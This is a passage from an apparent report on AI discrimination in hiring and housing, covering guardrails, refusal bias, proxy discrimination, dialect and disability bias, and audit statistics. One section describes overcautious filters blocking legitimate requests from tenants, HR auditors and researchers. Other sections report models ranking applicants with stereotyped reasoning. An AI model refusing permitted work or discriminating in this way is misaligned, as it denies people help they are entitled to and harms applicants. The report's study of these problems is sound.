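An employer could provide the missing context in advance. Its policy might forbid selection by postcode except for jobs with emergency call-outs, and a guardrail model could then check each request against the policy and the job description. Many guardrail models are trained to recognise a fixed set of risks, so the employer would need one that can apply rules it was not trained on.

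*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten general models and five specialised guardrail models identify which rules in a policy a conversation breaks. The models had to name every broken rule in each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The researchers wrote three versions of the policy for each conversation, with about 20 rules on average.

In the easiest version, each rule stood alone, although some that did not apply to the conversation were on the same topic. The next version added exceptions, which could excuse a violation, and conditions, which could turn acceptable behaviour into a violation. The hardest version used invented concepts in its rules, so that a model could not rely on what it had already learned about safety.

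GPT-5.5 did best. It identified exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of the easiest cases, 35.3% of cases with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% of the hardest cases.

These figures make models look less reliable than they would be for an employer enforcing a single rule, because one mistake anywhere in the policy counts as failure. If a model judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the whole policy right about 54% of the time. GPT-5.5 may therefore be quite reliable on any one simple rule.

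The fall from 54.0% to 35.3% is more worrying for proxy discrimination, because a ban on postcodes with an exception for call-out jobs is the type of rule that made the task harder. Stronger models have appeared since, and Zhang and colleagues got better results by giving the policy more structure. An employer could therefore write a separate short policy for each kind of job, which would remove many of the exceptions.

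What a guardrail stops also depends on who writes the policy it applies. In the hiring experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, the company's own policy called for unlawful questions, so a guardrail that faithfully applied it would let them through.

### Training the chatbot to answer differently

A developer can train the chatbot itself instead of placing a filter in front of it. Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot*. Their training data contained 16,610 general property questions, 7,162 examples of how to handle requests that could lead to violations, and 1,716 longer conversations. GPT-4o generated the answers.

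The chatbot refuses outright only if the request contains hateful language. Otherwise it explains why the request could lead to a violation, gives as much lawful help as it can and, where necessary, refers the user to a specialist. For example, a Christian user asked for neighbourhoods in Irvine, California, that had beach access and suited their religious beliefs. GPT-4o recommended areas and mentioned their churches. The trained model declined to choose areas by religion but suggested several near the beach.

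This is more useful than blocking the request, but the difference between an allowed request and a prohibited one can be small. Under Zillow's labelling rules, the user could have asked for a home near a church and received an answer.

The researchers had AI judges pick the safer of two answers, one from the trained model and one from another model. The judges picked the trained model's answer over the original Llama 3 8B's in 85% of cases and never picked the original's. They picked it over the much larger Llama 3 70B's in 72% of cases and over GPT-4o's in 48%, with another 45% of the GPT-4o comparisons tied. On ordinary questions from first-time buyers, GPT-4o's answers won 39% of comparisons and the trained model's won 13%.

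A small model can evidently learn the intended behaviour. It is less certain that the model then complies with the law, because AI models judged the answers and Zillow's researchers had defined what a safe answer should look like. The training data also favours obvious violations, because the team ran Zillow's classifier over its own dataset and kept the requests classified as violations with the highest confidence. The chatbot may therefore have learned least about the subtle requests that the classifier also tends to miss.

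### Refusals that protect some groups more than others

A general-purpose chatbot's refusals are less predictable, and they can depend on which group the user names. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B on 32,800 prompts, made by inserting each of 41 groups into 800 templates for harmful requests. It sorted the answers into compliance, full refusal, and partial refusal, where the model complied but added a disclaimer.

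All three models refused requests about Mexicans at some of the highest rates, and requests about Americans, Canadians or French people at some of the lowest. Among religious groups, they refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Gemini and Llama complied least often with requests about transgender people and most often with those about men and women. GPT-4o's compliance did not differ significantly by gender.

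One of the prompts was a request for an essay on why Canadians should not have significant roles in technology firms. The model wrote the essay and added a disclaimer that it did not intend to perpetuate stereotypes. The disclaimer does not help a Canadian applicant if a manager acts on the rest of the text.

Developers may have concentrated on the groups that suffer most from online abuse. That would be understandable for offensive text, but it fits discrimination law less well, because the law protects men as well as women, and Christians as well as Muslims, from exclusion by employers. A model that refuses to leave Muslims off a shortlist but agrees to leave off atheists would still help an employer break the law.

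But the study does not show that models do this. It tested requests for harmful writing about groups, not for decisions about applicants, and did not include race or age. The models tested are also several generations old. The same method would work well for hiring requests, and an employer could test its own assistant with requests that differ only in the group to be excluded.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Silenced Biases* that fairness tests which count a refusal as a fair answer can hide biases the model still has.

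### Checking the answer

A filter on the answer can catch problems that the user did not ask for. For example, a filter on the request might have let through Blackham's question about what age group to hire, but a filter on the answer could have flagged "aged 21 to 30".

Such checks suit job adverts and interview questions well, because the text itself can be the violation or evidence of one. A block list could reliably find the phrases named in the US rule on age in job adverts, but not subtler hints of an age preference.

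Rankings are much harder to check, because a list of names gives a filter no wording to flag.

An example from the *FairHome* paper shows the same difficulty with steering. A model recommended the Seattle areas of Central District and Rainier Valley for black families, Capitol Hill and Greenwood for white families, and Queen Anne and Belltown for Asian families. A filter could flag these answers because they named the groups. If the model had recommended Capitol Hill and Greenwood without naming a group, nobody could have recognised this as steering unless they also saw what it recommended to the other groups.

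The system could run a paired test on every request by generating a second answer with the user's race changed and comparing the two before showing either. This would increase running costs, and a single comparison would often mislead because answers can vary by chance even when the request is identical. For a CV, it would also be hard to know what to change, as the earlier experiments on names, universities and writing style suggest.

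### The cost of blocking too much

People who want to prevent discrimination often have to mention it. A tenant might copy a line from an advert saying that the landlord doesn't accept housing vouchers, and ask whether this is legal. Her message contains the same sentence that Zillow labels as a violation, so an overcautious filter would block her request for legal information because of what the landlord wrote. An HR department checking last year's shortlists for age bias has to give the assistant the candidates' ages. A researcher who runs paired tests has to submit the same application under different identities.

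The providers' rules can also hinder auditors. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which someone could interpret as covering an outside audit for bias, although it grants exceptions to some partners. Google says it may make exceptions for scientific or educational purposes. Anthropic has programmes that let users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, and a similar programme for people who audit AI systems for discrimination seems sensible.

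Housing chatbots could also withhold information that buyers legitimately need. A parent may have ordinary reasons to ask about schools or safety, but the answer can also discriminate by steering buyers towards or away from certain neighbourhoods. A developer worried about lawsuits may prefer a chatbot that doesn't discuss neighbourhoods at all. Home seekers with plenty of time or a good estate agent will find the information elsewhere, while others may go without it.

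Lo tested for this drawback and expected more refusals when a prompt revealed the renter's identity. The models never refused or withheld information, whatever the prompt revealed. This is reassuring for the task tested, but ranking flats by rent and commute rarely requires a model to discuss the neighbours. The result does not show what happens when a buyer asks an open question about an area, or when a company adds its own strict filter.

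### Keeping a log

A log has the advantage of stopping nobody, and it can reveal patterns that no single request shows. A recruiter who asks once for recent graduates may be filling a traineeship. If she specifies recent graduates in 12 searches for senior managers, someone should ask her why.

Model providers already monitor use to some extent. According to its page on enforcing the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google combines automated systems with human review. It notifies users whose violations it confirms, may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, and lets them appeal. Google's examples of misuse include fraud, privacy violations and illegal activity in general, but do not specifically mention discrimination or hiring. Anthropic may warn users, limit their access or close their accounts, and says that a blocked answer does not by itself mean the user broke the rules.

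But a provider is poorly placed to recognise proxy discrimination. It may have the recruiter's request and the CVs she pasted in, but it does not know whom the company interviewed or hired. The employer has that information, yet the UK regulator found in 2026 that few of the organisations it spoke to regularly checked outcomes for bias.

For such a check, the employer would need to log the prompts, the system prompt, the model version, the job description and all the applications, including the rejected ones. A reviewer could then rerun the search without the suspicious criterion and see which rejected applicants make the shortlist. Because applicants' files are sensitive, the employer would also need to set a date for deleting them. If it deletes the rejected applications as soon as the search ends, a reviewer will be able to see that the recruiter asked for recent graduates, but not whom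 she excluded.

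## Why does removing race, sex or age leave discrimination by proxy in place?

An employer could try to prevent discrimination by deleting race, sex and age from applicants' files before the AI system reads them. The system then can't use those entries, but it can still use any remaining information that correlates with race, sex or age.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job in one city, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The city is segregated, so 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in the north. A user asks for northern applicants only. The shortlist contains 400 people from group A and 100 from group B, so the selection rate is 80% for group A and 20% for group B.

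The user's request named no group and did not depend on the column that records each applicant's group, so deleting that column would have left the same 500 people on the list. But deleting it would have stopped anyone from calculating the two selection rates afterwards.

Some columns in a dataset reveal a deleted characteristic almost perfectly. Weerts and colleagues examined a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US Census, which researchers often use to test fairness methods. It has one column for each person's sex and another for their relationship to the householder. Almost everyone listed as a husband is male and almost everyone listed as a wife is female, so deleting the sex column does almost nothing to hide the sex of these people.

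### How weak signals add up

Most clues are weaker than that, but they add up. Imagine a signal, perhaps a sport or a type of school, that 70% of group A and 30% of group B have. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* measures how much such a signal reveals with a form of Bayes' rule:

odds of A after the signal = odds before × (share of A with the signal ÷ share of B with the signal).

If the groups are equal in size, the odds that an applicant belongs to A start at 1 to 1. One signal that points to A multiplies the odds by 70/30, or about 2.33, which gives a 70% chance. Three independent signals that all point to A multiply the odds by 2.33³, or about 12.7, which gives a chance of 12.7/13.7, or 93%.

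Only about 37% of applicants have either all three signals or none, and a guess about them would be right 93% of the time. The others have a mixture, and a guess about them would still be right only 70% of the time. Over all applicants, three signals raise the accuracy of the guess from 70% to 78%. Fifteen signals of the same strength would raise it to 95%.

"Independent" means, within each group, people who have one signal are no more likely than others to have another. Real signals overlap. For example, a person's school often depends on their postcode. If two of the three signals always occurred together, they would count as one signal, and the chance would be 84% instead of 93%.

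How well the signals identify members of A also depends on the group's size. If A made up only 3% of the applicants, the same three signals would raise the chance that someone belongs to A to 28%. Guessing that any one such person belongs to A would usually be wrong, but the chance is still about nine times A's share of the applicants, so a system that rewarded these signals would strongly favour A.

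Some combinations of attributes reveal far more than each attribute does alone. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age proves that someone is a man, but together they do if everyone over that age attended before the change.

Proxies are harder to find in a CV or covering letter than in a spreadsheet of 20 columns, where a person can check what each column reveals. An applicant's schools, clubs, dates, spelling and phrasing can all act as signals of race, sex or age. That may be why a program could still usually guess the assigned gender in the experiment on AI-written CVs described earlier.

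A model can disadvantage a group without first identifying who belongs to it. If its training text links certain phrases with low-paid work, and one group uses those phrases more often, that group's applicants may rank lower. An employer would have to delete most of an applicant's letter to remove every such clue.

### Why the system prefers the north

A preference for northern applicants could arise because the user wants to exclude group B, because a system has learned that group B does worse on some measure, or because living in the north helps with the job.

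If the user wants to exclude group B, the postcode is an intentional proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) treats redlining as the classic case. After laws forbade financial firms to consider race, many used location instead, refusing to serve mainly black areas. The firms cited other reasons, but insurance textbooks from the 1950s had told underwriters to find out applicants' race and ethnicity. Later studies found that redlining did not accurately reflect the areas' risk.

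Prince and Schwarcz also cite *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that fired an employee whose pension was close to vesting. Pension rights depended on years of service, which correlate with age. The court held that years of service and age are still distinct, so firing someone over his pension is not in itself age discrimination. It would be if the employer targeted people with a certain pension status because it assumed they were older.

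It is uncertain how often people use proxies to discriminate intentionally. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that unintentional discrimination was the more pressing concern. They argued that discrimination at work was already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer had little to gain from using complex and costly data analysis to hide it. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes accidental proxy discrimination as probably more common. But the 2015 argument about complexity and cost is weaker now, because a chatbot user can type a familiar proxy in seconds.

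### Proxies that a system finds by itself

Prince and Schwarcz were mainly concerned with proxies that nobody chose. In their example, a life insurer uses an AI system to set prices, and the system charges members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns to improve African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly increase the risk of some cancers. People with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join, so membership helps to predict claims. The insurer asked only for accurate predictions and may not know that the system uses membership of the group.

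They conclude that the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information but probably not on race, even if black customers pay more. Membership of the group would not help the system predict claims if it already knew each customer's genetic risk, but it would still help if the system knew each customer's race instead. Any higher prices for black customers are therefore a side effect of the link between membership and genes.

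Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination virtually inevitable when the law bans the use of a characteristic that predicts the outcome and no lawful data captures the same information more directly. Removing the obvious proxies only leads the system to less obvious ones. If an insurer deleted genetic tests and family history, the system might rely on television habits, spending or location instead. More data makes the problem worse because it offers more substitutes.

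In other cases, more data solves the problem. Suppose a job requires tall people, but the system has no data on height. It could use sex as a rough guide to height, and if the law forbids that, it might use what applicants watch on Netflix as a guide to their sex. Once the employer supplies the applicants' heights, neither proxy is necessary. Prince and Schwarcz describe a similar chain of proxies, in which age stands in for years since graduation, which stands in for comfort with new technology. Testing applicants on the technology would make both of those proxies unnecessary.

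Their argument applies to systems trained to predict a particular outcome, such as claims or staff turnover. It fits scoring software trained on past employees, or an assistant that tracks how earlier hires turned out, more closely than it fits a general-purpose chatbot. It does not show that such a chatbot must discriminate in this way, because nobody has trained it on the employer's records.

It also assumes that the records are accurate, but they may reflect prejudice. Barocas and Selbst explain that if an employer has consistently rejected applicants from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a system trained on those decisions may learn to reject such applicants too. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that trained a program on its old admissions files in the 1980s. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the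 people who made the earlier decisions apparently had. In such cases, group membership predicts only what prejudiced people decided, not who would do well.

### Criteria that are relevant to the job

A criterion can also be useful for reasons unrelated to any group and still exclude one group more than another. Barocas and Selbst (2016) analysed this problem under American employment law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. Their testimony gives the example of Evolv, whose software predicted which employees would soon leave. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It left distance out because many cities are segregated, so distance could correlate strongly with race. Other companies used distance for the same purpose.

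Barocas and Selbst say the problem with models that discriminate by proxy is that they are "too good". They accurately reflect an unequal world, in which one group lives further from jobs.

The choice of goal can also cause discrimination by proxy, even before a system looks for patterns. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, and so face more traffic and train delays, this definition counts against them even when they do better work.

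Once someone has deleted the group column, it can be impossible to tell whether distance or group membership explains the pattern. Suppose the employer in the divided city trains a system on 1,000 past employees, distributed like the applicants. Of these employees, 16% of the northerners and 34% of the southerners left within a year. The table gives two sets of invented figures that would produce these rates.

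| Explanation | Employees | Left, north | Left, south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group matters | Group A | 10% | 10% |
| | Group B | 40% | 40% |
| Only the distance matters | Group A | 16% | 34% |
| | Group B | 16% | 34% |
| Either | Everyone | 16% | 34% |

Without the group column, the system has only the last row, so it learns to prefer northerners in both cases. With the column, an analyst could compare people from the same group. If only the group matters, a northerner from group B is just as likely to leave as a southerner from group B, and the postcode helps predict who leaves only because it indicates the group. Members of group B may leave more often because managers treat them badly, in which case the system would keep out new applicants from group B because of the company's own behaviour.

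Real data is seldom this simple. Prince and Schwarcz point out that women outlive men partly for biological reasons, partly because of measurable habits such as smoking, and partly for social reasons that are hard to measure. An insurer's system that guesses sex from social media likes would draw on all three at once. Prince and Schwarcz concede that predicting how likely a particular system is to discriminate by proxy is immensely difficult, if not impossible.

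### Which cases count as proxy discrimination

Tschantz found that definitions of proxy discrimination differ. The US Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) has the narrowest one here, using "unlawful proxy discrimination" only for neutral criteria that an organisation designs or applies intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. Prince and Schwarcz add proxies that a system learns because membership in a protected group predicts the outcome. Other scholars, including Barocas and Selbst, also apply the term "proxy" to relevant criteria that merely happen to correlate with such a group.

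| Why the criterion is used | Attorney General | Prince and Schwarcz | Wider usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants to reach a protected group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group membership itself predicts the outcome | No | Yes | Yes |
| The criterion is relevant and happens to correlate | No | No | Yes |

The Attorney General's guidance is aimed largely at diversity programmes. Under this definition, a federally funded employer could be using an unlawful proxy if it recruited in the south of the divided city to hire more people from group B, but not if its system had learned to favour applicants from the north without anyone intending that result. The guidance still advises organisations to check neutral criteria for proxy effects before adopting them.

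Prince and Schwarcz have good reason to distinguish learned proxies from coincidental correlations. A law that forbids insurers to use genetic information is meant to protect people with risky genes from higher prices. If a system reconstructs that information from other data, those people pay more anyway, which defeats the law's purpose. Deleting obvious proxies won't prevent this, though it may be enough when a criterion is just poorly chosen.

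But the reason for the correlation makes no difference to an applicant from group B who was turned down for a job because of their address. The narrower definitions therefore seem more useful for deciding what to do about a discriminatory result than for deciding which results to investigate.

According to Weerts and colleagues, UK courts can treat a neutral criterion as direct discrimination even if there was no bad motive, but only if everyone it disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool was free to people who had reached state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not. The request for northern applicants would not meet this test, because it also excludes 100 people from group A.

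### Dialect as a proxy

Language models can react to a proxy that applicants never deliberately put in their files, such as dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) studied African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many black Americans speak. The researchers gave models texts in this dialect and in standard American English, and asked the models to judge the writers. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning. The method comes from experiments in which people rate speakers after hearing recordings in different dialects.

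The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English even though the prompts did not mention race, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). In an imaginary murder trial, the models also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect.

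Larger models did not judge people who wrote in the dialect more fairly, and neither did models trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model accordingly. This training widened the gap between what the models said about black people when asked openly and how they judged people who wrote in the dialect. A model could therefore have done well on a test that only asked it about race.

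The models in that work are old now, but the problem persists. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version that people had written to preserve its meaning. The models rated both versions from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They generally gave the standard versions higher scores on the positive traits and lower scores on the negative ones.

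The difference was larger when a model rated both versions side by side than when it rated them separately. This is a concern for recruitment, because ranking applicants means comparing them. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further. In other versions of Llama, however, side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase the bias when the prompt did not name the dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced bias on some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but not consistently when they compared tweets side by side. An instruction against bias often helped too, but its effect varied between runs.

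Findings from tweets may not apply to job applications, because many people who speak a dialect write to employers in standard English. The risk is probably greater in chat-based assessments and transcripts of video interviews, where applicants have less time to edit themselves. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026. But the audits that found newer models neutral towards black names, or even favourable to them, tested names, not dialect, so they don't show how those models treat dialect. The problem is not limited to the United States. Kondapally and colleagues cite research in which models judged speakers of German dialects more negatively than speakers of standard German.

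### Awards that suggest a disability

Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) tested a different kind of clue by making six new versions of a team member's CV, which was about ten pages long. Each version added four items that implied a disability: a scholarship, an award, a seat on a diversity panel and membership of a student organisation. Five versions each suggested one of deafness, blindness, cerebral palsy, autism or depression, and the sixth referred to disability in general.

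GPT-4 then ranked each new version against the original for a real research job at a software company. The new versions contained everything in the original plus some achievements, so they should have ranked first every time, but they did so in only a quarter of the 60 trials.

GPT-4 used stereotypes in its explanations. It described the CV with an autism leadership award as having "less emphasis on leadership roles". It described the CV that referred to depression as having an additional focus on diversity and "personal challenges", although that CV did not mention challenges.

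The researchers next gave GPT-4 written instructions to avoid bias against disabled people and follow principles of disability justice. The new versions of the CV then came first in 37 of the 60 trials. The autism CV still came first only three times out of ten and the depression CV only twice, the same as before.

Each CV had only ten trials, so the figures for individual disabilities are rough. The added items also included diversity work, so GPT-4 may have been marking down an interest in diversity as well as disability. Models have changed a good deal since, but Wang, Shen and Thaler's 2026 finding on disabled candidates suggests the penalty may not have disappeared.

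Deleting a "disability" field would have made no difference in this test, because the information was in the awards. Deleting the awards would have made all the CVs identical and removed the bias, but the applicants would have lost credit for a scholarship and a prize they had won.

### What it costs to remove every proxy

The same difficulty arises with most useful information. Years of experience reveal an applicant's age, but they also help an employer judge whether the applicant can do the job. If an employer removed every date, school, address, club and job title that correlates with a protected characteristic, it would have little left to base a choice on. Evolv gave up one of its best predictors when it dropped commuting distance, and a company with less data might be more reluctant to do the same.

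A middle option is to keep a piece of information but make it less revealing. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* gives the example of the length of a person's credit history, which lenders find useful but may not be allowed to use if it acts as a proxy for age. A lender could cap the figure, for example by counting every history over ten years as ten. A 35-year history, which only an older borrower can have, would then look the same as a ten-year history, which many younger people have. The paper proposes a more general method that adjusts a revealing feature automatically, and tests it on artificial and public datasets. Its author works for the lender Upstart, which has an interest in keeping such data usable.

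Removing information can even hurt the people the removal is meant to protect. Barocas and Selbst note that employers often rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, and members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often. More detailed evidence of skill can help employers find good candidates they would otherwise overlook. If an employer deletes that evidence but keeps the name of the university, those candidates are worse off.

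Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes a paradox in the law. An organisation must not consider the protected characteristic if it is to avoid disparate treatment, but it has to consider it to avoid disparate impact, because it can't otherwise tell whom its criteria exclude. Cofone recommends altering the data instead of blocking it.

In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strongly a criterion must correlate with a group before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify its use anyway. Barocas still made the same point four years later in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019).

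Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes comparing the available systems instead of looking for a fixed limit. If two systems predict loan repayment equally well and only one uses postcodes, the lender should choose the one that doesn't. This rule is sensible when the systems are equally accurate, but when the one that relies less on proxies is also somewhat less accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop limits over time.

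## How can proxy discrimination be detected?

A single repeated application exposed an alleged age limit in recruitment software. A woman over 55 applied online to iTutorGroup, a company that hired Americans to teach English to students in China. According to HR Dive's summary of the complaint in the later lawsuit, the software rejected her immediately. She applied again about a day later with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

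The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup in May 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company agreed to pay $365,000, and the EEOC (2023) said it had rejected more than 200 applicants. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* records that a federal court approved the settlement in September 2023. If the company starts hiring American tutors again, it may not ask for dates of birth before making a job offer.

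No court ruled on the facts. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), the company denied all the allegations and disputed that its tutors were employees protected by the age law. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the complaint describes only an age cut-off and a form that asked for a date of birth, although many commentators called this the EEOC's first case about AI discrimination in hiring.

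A rule based on date of birth is easy to detect because it produces the same result every time and an applicant can change the date she enters. If the software had instead preferred recent graduates, changing her date of birth would have made no difference, and she would have had to guess which other detail mattered. Even if she had guessed the graduation year, her two results would not have shown that the preference excluded older people more often than younger ones. Showing that requires comparing the results of many applicants.

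### Comparing outcomes

The usual method compares *selection rates*, the share of each group's applicants that a system selects. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the *impact ratio*. In the divided city described earlier, the system responded to a request for northern applicants by selecting 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.25.

Under the *four-fifths rule* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group. The EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to rescind the rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The rule does not cover age, but the same ratio can be calculated for any group.

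The ratio is a poor guide when the numbers are small. Suppose the recruiter's 400 applicants divide equally into two groups, and her assistant shortlists 12 people from one and eight from the other. The selection rates are 6% and 4%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the shortlist fails the rule. But a random draw of 20 applicants would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

A *significance test* calculates that probability. By convention, auditors take a gap seriously if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce one at least that large. The recruiter's shortlist would have to be split at least 15 to five to meet this standard.

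With large groups, the four-fifths rule can miss a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. For example, if a system selects 20% of 50,000 people in one group and 19% of 50,000 in another, the ratio is 0.95, well above the 0.8 limit. Under the regulation, a gap within the limit can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

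An auditor can work out in advance how many applicants a test needs. If the groups are equal in size and their selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. The auditor needs about 1,440 people per group to distinguish 20% from 16%, a ratio of exactly 0.80. Distinguishing 20% from 18% takes about 6,030 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

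At 400 applicants per vacancy, the first comparison would need the applicants from about seven vacancies, and the second would need those from about 30. A crude proxy is much easier to detect, because fewer than 20 people from each group would usually be enough to reveal the difference between 80% and 20%.

Selection rates also depend on what counts as being selected. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score 801 real applicants for Texas teaching jobs on a scale of 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as success, black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants had higher rates, and when a 3 was enough, there was almost no difference. These estimates were imprecise because there were so few applicants, but an employer could pick whichever cut-off made its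 system look fair.

Even a large and significant gap does not prove that a system used a proxy, since the groups may differ in their qualifications for the job. Selection rates also leave out anyone an advert deterred from applying.

### When nobody has recorded the group

To calculate a selection rate, an auditor must know who belongs to each group, but that information is often missing. The Texas applications did not include self-reported race and sex, so Gaebler and colleagues had people judge both from the applicants' interview videos.

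American regulators are about to have less data too. In December 2026 the EEOC voted to end a requirement, in place since 1966, that companies report their workers' race and sex, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The agency had used the reports to look for signs of discrimination. The reports didn't include rejected applicants, so they could not directly reveal a biased shortlist, but they could help the agency decide which employers to examine.

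Lenders often estimate race instead, with a method called *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname in census data and adjusts this for the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname in the divided city belong to group A, so the odds that an applicant with this name belongs to A are 70 to 30. A northern address is four times as common in group A as in group B, so it raises the odds to 280 to 30, or a probability of about 90%. A southern address lowers the probability to about 37%.

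BISG estimates only race and ethnicity, so it cannot help detect discrimination by age, religion or disability. Its estimates can also be wrong, and the UK regulator raised the same concern about similar estimates in recruitment software.

Wrong group labels usually make a gap in selection rates look smaller than it is. If groups A and B are the same size, their true selection rates are 20% and 16%, and labels are right 80% of the time, then 80% of the people labelled A are from A and 20% are from B. Their selection rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 16% = 19.2%, and the rate for people labelled B is 16.8%. The auditor sees a gap of 2.4 points instead of 4, and needs nearly three times as many people to detect it.

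| True selection rates | Apparent gap, correct labels | People needed per group | Apparent gap, labels 80% right | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 16% | 4 points | 1,440 | 2.4 points | 4,010 |
| 20% and 18% | 2 points | 6,030 | 1.2 points | 16,750 |

The impact ratio also changes, rising in the first row from a true value of 0.80 to an apparent 0.875, which looks safely within the four-fifths rule. With labels this unreliable, the true ratio would have to fall to about 0.69 before the apparent ratio reached 0.80.

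This calculation assumes that, within each group, the system is no more likely to select people with wrong labels than people with correct ones. That is false if the system selects people using the same information the auditor used to guess their group. Suppose the auditor labels every northerner A and every southerner B, which is again right 80% of the time. The request for northern applicants then appears to select all of group A and nobody from group B. The true rates are 80% and 20%, so the wrong labels exaggerate the gap instead of hiding it.

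*Now You See Me Now You Don't* warns that BISG, the standard method of filling in missing data on race, fails in this way when an auditor tests the textbook example of a proxy, a postcode.

### Paired tests and what they miss

A paired test avoids both the missing data and the question of qualifications, because the auditor invents the applicants. Gaebler and colleagues changed names, titles, pronouns and similar details to make eight versions of each Texas application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. To check that the changes worked, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

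Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer carry no information about which group the model favours. Gao and colleagues therefore used *McNemar's test*, which considers only the split pairs. If *b* of these favour one group and *c* favour the other, the test calculates

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*).

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's split pairs, divided 953 to 443, give about 186. With only ten split pairs, an eight-to-two division would give 2.5, which is too low to rule out chance, and a nine-to-one division would give 4.9.

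Because split pairs can be rare, an auditor may need thousands of pairs, but invented applicants are easy to create. The pairs should also come from many jobs. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job advert. A model may treat all four alike, so they checked that their results held when they counted each advert as one observation.

A paired test can miss proxy discrimination because it measures only the effect of what the auditor changed. Suppose an auditor in the divided city submits every application twice, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B, but keeps the address the same. A system that selects northerners will treat the two copies identically, so the auditor will find no discrimination, even though the system selects 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

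Real applications carry the same risk. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the Texas files, the differences between groups' selection rates hardly changed, and the models could still infer race and sex accurately. The researchers conclude that a name-based test would provide only limited assurance about a system that never sees names.

Changing the postcode would have exposed the preference for northerners immediately, but only if the auditor had thought to change it. A CV contains hundreds of details, and the proxy may be a combination of several. An auditor could change the school, the clubs and the phrasing together, but then the two applicants might no longer be equally qualified.

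If the auditor has the user's request, it is often better to vary the request and leave the applications unchanged. The auditor could run the recruiter's 400 files through the assistant once with her preference for recent graduates and once without it. If the first shortlist has nobody over 50 and the second has six people over 50, and the difference persists when the auditor repeats both runs, her criterion caused it. The auditor does not need to know which details in the CVs the assistant relied on. This comparison would also work for a vague criterion such as "will fit in", but it cannot show whether the job justified the criterion.

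### Searching for a proxy inside the system

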